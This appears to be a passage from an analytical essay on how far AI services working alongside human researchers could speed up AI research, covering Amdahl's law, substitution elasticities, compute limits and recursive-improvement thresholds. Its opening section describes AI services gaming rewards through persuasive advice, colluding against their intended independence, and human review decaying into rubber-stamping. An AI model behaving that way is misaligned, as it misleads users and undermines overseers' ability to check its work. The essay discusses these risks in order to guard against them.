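A research suite could acquire a goal in much the same way if the company kept the services whose proposals researchers accepted most often. Drexler analysed a closely related problem with AI advice. Let *p* be the probability that a person follows the advice and *v* the value of the result if she does. Assume that nothing happens if she refuses. A system rewarded for results will try to maximise *p* × *v*. An honestly described experiment worth 10 that she has a 50% chance of accepting scores 5. An experiment worth 7 scores 6.3 if the system describes it so attractively that she has a 90% chance of accepting it.

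Drexler would reward the system only for *v*, the value of the result given that the user follows the advice, so the system would gain nothing by being persuasive. This should work for a single service as long as someone can estimate *v*, but Drexler warns that competition can still favour systems whose advice is appealing over systems whose advice is good. A company that keeps its most popular services creates this kind of competition, even if it trained each one only on *v*.

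Services might also cooperate in ways that people didn't intend. Drexler thinks this is fairly easy to prevent if a suite contains many different systems that have different information, retain no memory of earlier tasks and get rewards for finding one another's mistakes. But he also says that similarity among systems makes collusion easier, and copies of one general model are very similar. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be separate had coordinated. Companies should therefore test whether their services are independent.

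Human reviewers could catch some of these problems, but they tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Gwern describes how the American military struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading the human controllers to approve decisions without real review. Something similar could happen in a laboratory just because the services produce more results. If a researcher spends four hours a day on reviews, she can give 20 results 12 minutes each. With 400 results, she has 36 seconds for each, though the company can still truthfully say that a person approves everything.

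The two routes lose human oversight in different ways. When a company gives an automated worker a whole job, it gives up most of the intermediate checks at once. Somebody has to make that decision, and colleagues can object. With a suite, the company can lose the same checks one by one, as the services become more reliable and the reviews get shorter, without anyone deciding to remove the people. A suite starts with more places where a person could step in, but these help only if people keep reviewing the work.

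Drexler doesn't think this has to end in a single autonomous system. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he writes that people are working hard to prevent that outcome and that their efforts are probably adequate. A company that wanted to help could track how long its reviewers spend on each result and how many they reject. If they reject almost none, the services may be excellent, or nobody may be reading the results. To find out which, the company could occasionally slip in a deliberately bad result, such as a filter that throws away all the song lyrics, and see whether reviewers reject it.

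## How much a composite can speed research up

A company that keeps people involved in its research has to wait for them. How much this slows it down depends on how much of the work people still do, and on whether plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human judgement.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps less and less, because the rest takes as long as before. The same is true of a research project. Let *p* be the fraction of the original hours that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p* and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. The project as a whole is faster by a factor of

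1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

In the invented project on near-duplicates, building, running and communication take 65 of the 100 hours. If AI services do this work ten times faster, it takes 6.5 hours. The researcher still spends 35 hours on direction, design and analysis, so the project takes 41.5 hours and is 2.4 times faster. Even if the services worked instantly, the project would take 35 hours and be only 2.9 times faster.

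To go much further, the company has to shorten those 35 hours. Suppose the services halve them by suggesting designs and spotting oddities in the results, while still doing the other work ten times faster. The project then takes 24 hours, which makes it 4.2 times faster. That is a larger speedup than instant engineering would give with no help on judgement. If AI did everything instantly except choose a direction, which takes 5 hours, the project would be at most 20 times faster.

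These figures leave out the work of using the services. In a note on the limits of its measurements of AI's abilities, METR (2026) explains that converting those abilities into a speed-up requires counting the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for results and checking them. If this takes the researcher 10 hours, the 41.5 hours become 51.5 and the speed-up falls from 2.4 to 1.9. METR also warns that halving the number of interventions an AI system needs may not halve the human time, since its failures will probably be more complicated.

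### Making up for scarce judgement

Amdahl's law treats the 35 hours of judgement per project as fixed, but fast services might change how the researcher works. She used to choose her similarity cutoffs carefully because each one took hours to test. If testing takes her almost no time, she can try fifty cutoffs and think less about which to try. But she can't learn from testing filters whether near-duplicates were worth studying.

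Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For this project it is

*Y*ʳ = *h* *A*ʳ + (1 − *h*) *B*ʳ, with *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

*Y* is research output, *A* is the amount of work on tasks that only people can do, and *B* is the amount of work on everything else, each measured relative to its level before AI. The human share, *h*, is the fraction of the original hours spent on the human tasks, here 0.35. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0, more of one can't make up for less of the other at all, just as extra wheels don't help a bicycle factory that has run out of frames. The elasticity is called "constant" because σ doesn't change with the mix of work.

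Suppose the services do unlimited work, so that *B* becomes enormous. If σ is below 1, then *r* is negative and the term with *B* disappears. If the researcher goes on doing exactly as much of the human work as before, *A* is 1 and the most she can produce is

- 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 times the original output when σ = 0.5
- 1/0.35⁴ ≈ 67 times the original output when σ = 0.8

But the services have also freed 65 of her 100 hours. If she spends those hours on direction, design and analysis too, *A* rises to 100/35, and both ceilings rise by the same factor, to 8.2 and 190.

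For services that are fast but not infinitely fast, let *g* be the factor by which they speed up their share of the work, and *U* the researcher uplift, meaning the factor by which AI multiplies her output. If she divides her time as well as possible, then

1/*U*ᵏ = *h* + (1 − *h*)/*g*ᵏ, with *k* = 1 − σ.

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. The table gives her uplift for several elasticities.

| Elasticity σ | Services 10 times faster | Services 100 times faster | Unlimited service work | Unlimited service work, but no extra time for human tasks |
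|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.61 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 190 | 67 |

When services are ten times faster, the elasticity makes fairly little difference, but it matters a great deal once they are very fast. People who agree about how much AI helps researchers today can therefore still disagree widely about how much a composite will eventually speed research up.

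Nobody has a good estimate of σ for research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 as a baseline and considers values from 0 to 0.83. The baseline comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and other such models rely on estimates of how machines substitute for workers in general. Replacing factory workers with machines is rather different from a researcher running more experiments because she is unsure which one matters.

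Tadepalli doubts that quantity can always replace quality in research. Standard models of research measure all effort in the same units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, so a thousand copies of a system that can't choose a research direction would still leave that task undone.

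Unlimited service work is also unrealistic. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory's output can't exceed the combined labour of its people and its AI systems. If the AI systems supply five times as much labour as the staff, the limit is six times the original output, far below 190. With a human share of 0.35, the model gives 4.8 times at σ = 0.5 and 5.3 times at σ = 0.8. The very high ceilings matter only if AI labour is extremely abundant.

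### When one bad step spoils the project

A composite can also work fast and still get the wrong result. If a project needs all six of its phases to go right, and each goes right 90% of the time, the project succeeds only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. At 99% per phase, it succeeds 94% of the time. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

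If the researcher gets each phase right 99% of the time, but the services get each of building, running and communication right only 90% of the time, the composite's projects succeed 71% of the time. If she discovers failures only at the end and has to start again, each success takes an average of 59 hours (41.5 ÷ 0.71), compared with 106 hours if she works alone. This reduces the composite's speedup from 2.4 times to 1.8 times.

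That is probably too pessimistic, because failures in research often show up early and some of them are informative. A filter that deletes every song lyric, for example, can fail a quick test before anyone trains a model on its output. But the calculation also shows something that Amdahl's law misses, which is that good judgement becomes more valuable as the services around it improve. Raising the reliability of analysis from 90% to 99% adds about 5 percentage points to the project's chance of success if the other phases are at 90%, and nearly 9 points if they are at 99%.

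### Four models of what happens to the human share

The calculation so far assumes that the human share stays at 0.35. Much of the disagreement about automated research is over whether it would. Toner and colleagues found that participants in the CSET workshop kept talking past each other because they had different models of what would happen to the human share. The workshop report describes four of these models.

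The first is an explosion, in which AI takes over a growing fraction of the research and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is by then moving so fast that they are soon automated too. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires that people work at most 10 hours on the 100-hour project, even if everything else is instant. The limit falls to one hour for a hundredfold speed-up and six minutes for a thousandfold one. A composite could be a stage on the way to these speeds, but people couldn't go on making its decisions.

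In the "fizzle" model, automation also spreads, but the extra research doesn't improve AI enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early. The model assumes that returns to research are too low, so this could happen even if a laboratory handed all 100 hours of work to AI.

The third model, named after Amdahl's law, rests on the assumption that AI can automate some kinds of work, such as writing code and running experiments, but never others, such as inventing whole research programmes or operating data centres. In this model, progress speeds up and then stays at the pace that people can sustain.

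In the "expanding pie" model, AI automates one task after another, but researchers keep finding that further progress requires them to do something new. For example, once filters take almost no effort to build, a researcher may have two hundred of them, and someone has to work out which combination is safe to use in an AI model that is very expensive to train. Nobody had to do this when building one filter took a week. Research may still go very fast under the expanding pie model, with people at the centre of it.

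It will be hard to tell in advance which model is right. For example, when the workshop met in 2025, AI systems were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could see as a sign of limited intelligence and an optimist as a software problem that would soon go away. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would support the expanding pie model. They also suggest watching hiring. A company that lays off junior engineers and recruits scientists presumably expects to automate engineering first.

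Progress might also come in jumps. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares improvements to apples on a tree. Each new generation of agents picks the apples it can reach and quickly runs into diminishing returns, after which the company goes back to spending its money on people. A composite would then progress in a burst with each new model, and human work would determine the pace in between. METR (2026), in a note on measuring how well agents optimise, adds that people assisted by AI may sometimes do significantly better than agents alone, so people and agents could work together instead of alternating.

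The technology itself can also have an Amdahl-like limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), describes an AI system whose total computation is the sum of two necessary processes. If both use the same amount of computation and AI research reduces one to zero, the total only halves. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts", especially where results are easy to check.

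### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

All these models depend on an estimate of how much AI helps researchers now. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tries to work out what this implies for researcher uplift. He stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some colleagues disagree.

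Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Let *M* be the growth in code and β the share of time that used to go into coding. In the simplest model, where σ is 1, the uplift is

*U* = *M*^β = √8 ≈ 2.8.

It would be reasonable to expect a different answer for every σ, but Kwa finds that the answer hardly changes:

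| Elasticity σ between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The two unknowns offset each other. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding very fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If extra code is a good substitute for thinking, they will have moved time into coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same growth.

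The offset is almost exact because of a coincidence. For σ near 1, the proportional change in the uplift is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is zero when ln *M* = 2, or when *M* is e² ≈ 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08.

Kwa also uses the growth in code to put a lower limit on σ. If σ were 0, useful code would require a fixed proportion of other work. Researchers who used to code half the time could then at most double their useful output of code, even if coding took no time, because they could only double the time they spend on everything else. An eightfold increase would be impossible. So if Amdahl's law applies strictly to this kind of work, either much of the new code contributes nothing to research or coding used to take up far more than half of researchers' time.

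The uplift depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about the share of time spent coding. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very uncertain about it. The uplift is exactly 2 if coding takes one third of the time, and about 2.1 if it takes 35%, as building does in the invented project.

The new lines of code may not be equivalent to the old ones either. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4. People also write things they would once have skipped. METR staff have had AI redo a project's whole statistical analysis as a single sanity check, which may be worth doing when it takes almost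 no effort but isn't worth the work it would once have required. Developers may also write more code because it has become more fun. In the same trial, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 would require large effects of this kind, and settles on about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush is less convinced, and suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5. Dividing 8 by 3 gives 2.7, which implies an uplift of 1.6 if half the time is spent coding and 1.4 if 35% is. The coincidence no longer applies, because 2.7 is far from e², but the choice of σ still makes only a small difference. With 35% of the time spent coding, the uplift is 1.4 at σ = 1 and 1.5 at σ = 0.5. The mathematics in Kwa's estimate is therefore fairly robust,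 but the count of useful code it relies on is doubtful.

There are also reasons to expect a higher number. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they know how badly developers have judged their own speed.

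Kwa's figure is for "serial" uplift, equivalent to every researcher doing everything 2.8 times as fast. This differs from having 2.8 times as many researchers, who could get in each other's way, and from the uplift of the whole laboratory, which also needs chips.

### Chips limit both routes

Suppose the near-duplicates project needs four consecutive training runs of 18 hours each, and the researcher can't make progress during them. The project then takes 172 hours. With services that do their 65 hours of work ten times faster, it takes 113.5 hours, which is 1.5 times faster. An automated worker that did all the thinking and coding instantly would still need 72 hours, which is 2.4 times faster. Without the training runs, that worker would have been infinitely faster. Waiting for training runs reduces the speedup from both routes and narrows the gap between them.

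The researcher could start another project while she waits, so the gain may be larger than these figures in a laboratory with spare chips. But few laboratories have spare chips, and when every chip is busy, coming up with experiments faster mostly makes the queue longer.

Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to convert researcher uplift into laboratory uplift:

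laboratory uplift = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With no additional compute, a researcher uplift of 2.4 makes the laboratory 1.6 times faster, and an uplift of 20 makes it only 5.2 times faster. Doubling the laboratory's pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold per year, which by the same formula would make the laboratory another 1.6 times faster. A year of compute growth would then speed up the laboratory about as much as making three of the six phases ten times faster.

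The exponents in this formula are a judgement, and the formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looks at how far each company shifted from staff to compute as compute got cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted a lot, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers could make up for scarce compute fairly easily.

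But the companies' models also grew during those years, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that estimate is right, researchers could hardly make up for a lack of large experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development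 compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't by itself bias the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The same uncertainty appears in an exchange about *AI 2027*, whose "superhuman coder" leaves the research ideas to people and so forms a composite with them. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, argues that faster coding wouldn't speed research up nearly as much as the scenario requires, because much of the progress comes from messy work with data, including lucky finds. For example, researchers developing a model called Tülu 3 found that a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics. The essay adds that companies are so short of compute that they are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars'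 worth of it.

Greenblatt replied in the comments that *AI 2027* estimates that superhuman coders would make AI research only about 5 times faster, and that he would guess 3. The scenario's figure of 25 is for its superhuman AI researchers, which can also do the messy parts of research and amount to about 8 million workers. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, a laboratory uplift of 3 requires a researcher uplift of about 7, and a laboratory uplift of 5 requires about 19. With a human share of 0.35, both researcher uplifts are well above Amdahl's limit of 2.9. They would require an elasticity of substitution between human and service work of at least 0.47 and 0.64 respectively, which is possible but far from established.

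A laboratory might also be unable to use millions of AI workers at once. Epoch AI points out that the usual models let research effort grow without accounting for how quickly technology improves our ability to use so much of it in parallel. When a second training run depends on the results of the first, for example, adding workers doesn't let it start before the first has finished.

But they could make some of the runs unnecessary. Whitfill and Wu note that more thought can replace some experiments, because researchers can design them better or try ideas on small models first. Suppose ten more hours of thought let the researcher drop three of her four training runs. With fast services, her project then takes 69.5 hours and is 2.5 times faster, instead of 1.5 times. An automated worker with good research taste could save the same 54 hours of chip time. A composite can save those hours only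 if its people have the time and judgement to choose which runs to drop, or if its services can help them choose.

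## When AI progress would sustain itself

If AI makes a laboratory three times as fast, progress speeds up once. It keeps accelerating only if each better AI the laboratory builds brings the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so machines that can design better machines won't necessarily set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good was sure would follow. Tadepalli gives the removal of duplicated text from training data as an example of an easy gain that AI research has already used up.

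### Better AI against harder problems

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary company with fully automated research and a fixed number of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company's software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two AI researchers need three months to write six papers, and four need four and a half months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second lasts 1.5 months and the third about 1.1 months. Progress then accelerates, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start of the first doubling,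 so the model must stop being realistic before then.

At the tipping point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (This *r* is unrelated to the exponent *r* in the CES formula.) In the example that fizzles out, *r* is about 0.6, and in the one that accelerates it is about 1.7.

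The condition for acceleration follows from a short calculation. Let *E* be software efficiency and *Q* the total research effort so far, both measured relative to their levels when AI takes over the research. By the definition of *r*,

*E* = *Q*ʳ.

With fixed chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The effort they add each month is therefore proportional to *E*, and

d*Q*/d*t* = *c* × *E* = *c* × *Q*ʳ,

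where *c* is a constant. Dividing by *Q* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* × *Q*^(*r* − 1). If *r* is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Each doubling of AI software's efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows in the second case, AI software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year, which could change a lot.

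### What r might be

We can estimate *r* before anyone automates AI research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
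| Learning video games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They put the most weight on the estimate for image recognition, but even that ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure, 4, is very rough. It comes from dividing 28 by 7, because the typical family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

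Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates. Most cover only training efficiency and leave out both the improvements developers make after training and new abilities. Each of these might double *r*, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while computing power was growing quickly. With computing power fixed, their best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2.

These adjustments are as large as the differences they are supposed to settle, and no data determine their size. The measure of research effort is also poor, since it counts researchers without regard to their ability. And *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be a physical limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason this limit should lie just above human ability, so progress might go a long way before reaching it.

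Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. In a table of published results, Tadepalli lists 1.89 for language models and 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) for a later study of image recognition by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07. It compares the fall in the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance, a factor of about 2.5 a year, with the growth in research staff, a factor of about 2.4 a year. I use 1.2 as an illustration below, but a value under 1 would also fit the evidence.

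### When people still do part of the research

In a composite, doubling the efficiency of the services doesn't double the research effort, because the people don't double. Let *H* be the amount of human work, and suppose that it multiplies with the AI work:

research effort = *H*^(1 − *s*) × *E*ˢ.

Here *s* is AI's share of the effort. If it is 0.5, doubling the AI work multiplies total research effort by √2, or about 1.4. With a fixed number of people, the same calculation as before gives

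d*Q*/d*t* = *c* × *Q*^(*sr*),

and the proportional growth rate is *c* × *Q*^(*sr* − 1). Progress accelerates only if *s* × *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, AI's share has to exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

If humans still do a share of the research, progress can slow down instead of accelerating. In the imaginary company where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, full automation makes each doubling faster than the one before. If AI's share were only half, each doubling would raise the output of papers by a factor of about 1.41, which is less than 1.5. The first three doublings would then take 2, 2.12 and 2.25 months.

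In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *s*) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for several values of *r*.

| *r* | AI's share must exceed | Change in doubling time, share of 1 | Share of 0.8 | Share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Impossible | 35% longer | 55% longer | 90% longer |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% shorter | 2% longer | 26% longer |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% shorter | 19% shorter | No change |
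| 4 | 0.25 | 41% shorter | 32% shorter | 16% shorter |

With people doing half the work, a composite could therefore sustain its own acceleration only if *r* is above 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips.

Falling short of the threshold doesn't mean that progress has to be slow, since companies can also hire. If staff numbers keep growing at a steady rate, progress in this model eventually settles at

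(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *sr*)

times the rate it would have without AI. With an *r* of 1.2, that is 1.25 times if AI's share is 0.5, and five times if it is 0.8. The second company depends entirely on recruitment to keep up its pace, so its loop isn't self-sustaining. People outside might find it hard to tell the difference.

All this assumes that more AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work, though less and less well. If human work is an essential complement, research effort has a ceiling, as in the calculations for a single researcher. Once a laboratory reaches the ceiling, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, so progress slows however large *r* is. Each doubling takes 1.8 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.2 times as long if *r* is 4.

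This holds whenever AI does a fixed share of the work that is less than all of it. Even if people did only 1% of the work and research went 100 times as fast as before, it would then begin to slow down. The exception is if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

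### A human share that keeps shrinking

The human share will probably shrink, because more capable AI can take over more of the tasks. Davidson (2023) models this process for the whole economy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Progress in the model comes from "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms.

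According to Davidson's summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, AI starts to speed up its own development well before the end of this period, once it can do 20% of tasks. In his account, the effect is larger if AI research is easier to automate than other work. Davidson expected the effective compute used to train the largest models to grow more than fivefold, and possibly a hundredfold, each year between the two milestones.

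*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's prediction as about three years from 20% to 100%, with AI well beyond human ability within another year. Davidson gave about a 40% chance that the transition would take more than five years. The essay compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

A composite could cross the threshold for a self-sustaining loop in the same gradual way. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1% longer than the last when AI's share is 0.82, and about 1% less time when it is 0.85. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, so a 1% change would be about two days, which nobody could detect in practice. The composite might therefore reach full automation without anyone being able to say when the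 loop had become self-sustaining.

AI progress might sustain itself without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but their share can shrink towards zero. Human work always limits research output, but the limit rises as the human share shrinks. In the near-duplicates project, for example, with a human share of 35% and an elasticity of 0.61, the limit was about 15 times the original output. If the human share fell to 14%, the limit would rise to about 155 times.

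AI then has to improve fast enough in two ways. It has to take over the remaining human tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability progress, and become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, which is efficiency progress. If only efficiency improves, the company gets a vast amount of AI labour, but the tasks that still need people hold up its research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of total research more than doubles both the AI labour available and the limit set by human work.

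Tadepalli finds that capability progress is probably fast enough. In the baseline estimate, doubling research raises the limit about elevenfold but only slightly more than doubles efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. In another 37%, only capability progress was fast enough. Tadepalli stresses that these percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

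The capability estimate relies on METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

However, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in the near-duplicates project. The researcher spends 5 hours choosing a direction and 35 hours building the filter, so on this assumption AI would take over choosing the direction first, even though AI already does the building well. If research taste consists largely of short, hard decisions, the human share may shrink much more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, and capability might be the tighter limit after all.

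### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. This framing is useful for studying composites because it doesn't require deciding what fraction of the research is automated. The second quantity includes whatever help people get from AI.

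Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the first quantity, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the third quantity 6.5 in the units they use. The second quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

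The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI was making engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

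Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate too high. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would give about 6% per point. Research effort includes chips as well as labour, so if labour accounts for 55% of it, as in Greenblatt's formula, the figure falls to about 3%.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms across the whole development process improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the first quantity becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Only the 9% estimate would then exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency gains haven't sped up to match, the threshold is higher.

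An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but could become so in the near future. That seems fair, given how much depends on numbers that companies haven't published.

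### The dispute over chips

Most of these calculations let AI labour increase without an equal increase in the chips used for experiments. Whether research can work that way depends on how well labour can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in three cases, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If labour replaces chips easily, with an elasticity above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as before.
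- If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1.
- If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips stops the acceleration, just as a fixed supply of essential human work does.

In the middle case, the share works exactly like AI's share in a composite. With Greenblatt's 55% for labour, *r* has to be above 1.8 even for automated workers. A composite in which AI does 80% of the labour would need an *r* of about 2.3. (Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already makes some allowance for fixed chips, so it would be wrong to reduce it again.)

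Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on opposite sides of 1 and so lead to opposite conclusions. Their checks don't settle which is right. Using only the years since 2020 reduces the first estimate to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently reduces it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

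Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. For example, if a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment on such a model. But Whitfill and Wu's second estimate counts only near-frontier experiments. Better software also improves the best model a company can train, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run on the same chips doesn't change.

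Small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments gives a laboratory only a fixed number of extra experiments. To escape the bottleneck for long, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Automated workers with good taste might do so, and so might a composite, if its services improved at choosing and interpreting small experiments.

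Some discoveries may also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips might run out of improvements it can use. Another explanation for the gap is that companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that suited a growing supply. In that case, they might find different algorithms once the supply stopped growing.

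Training time is another obstacle, because each new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful model. It could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

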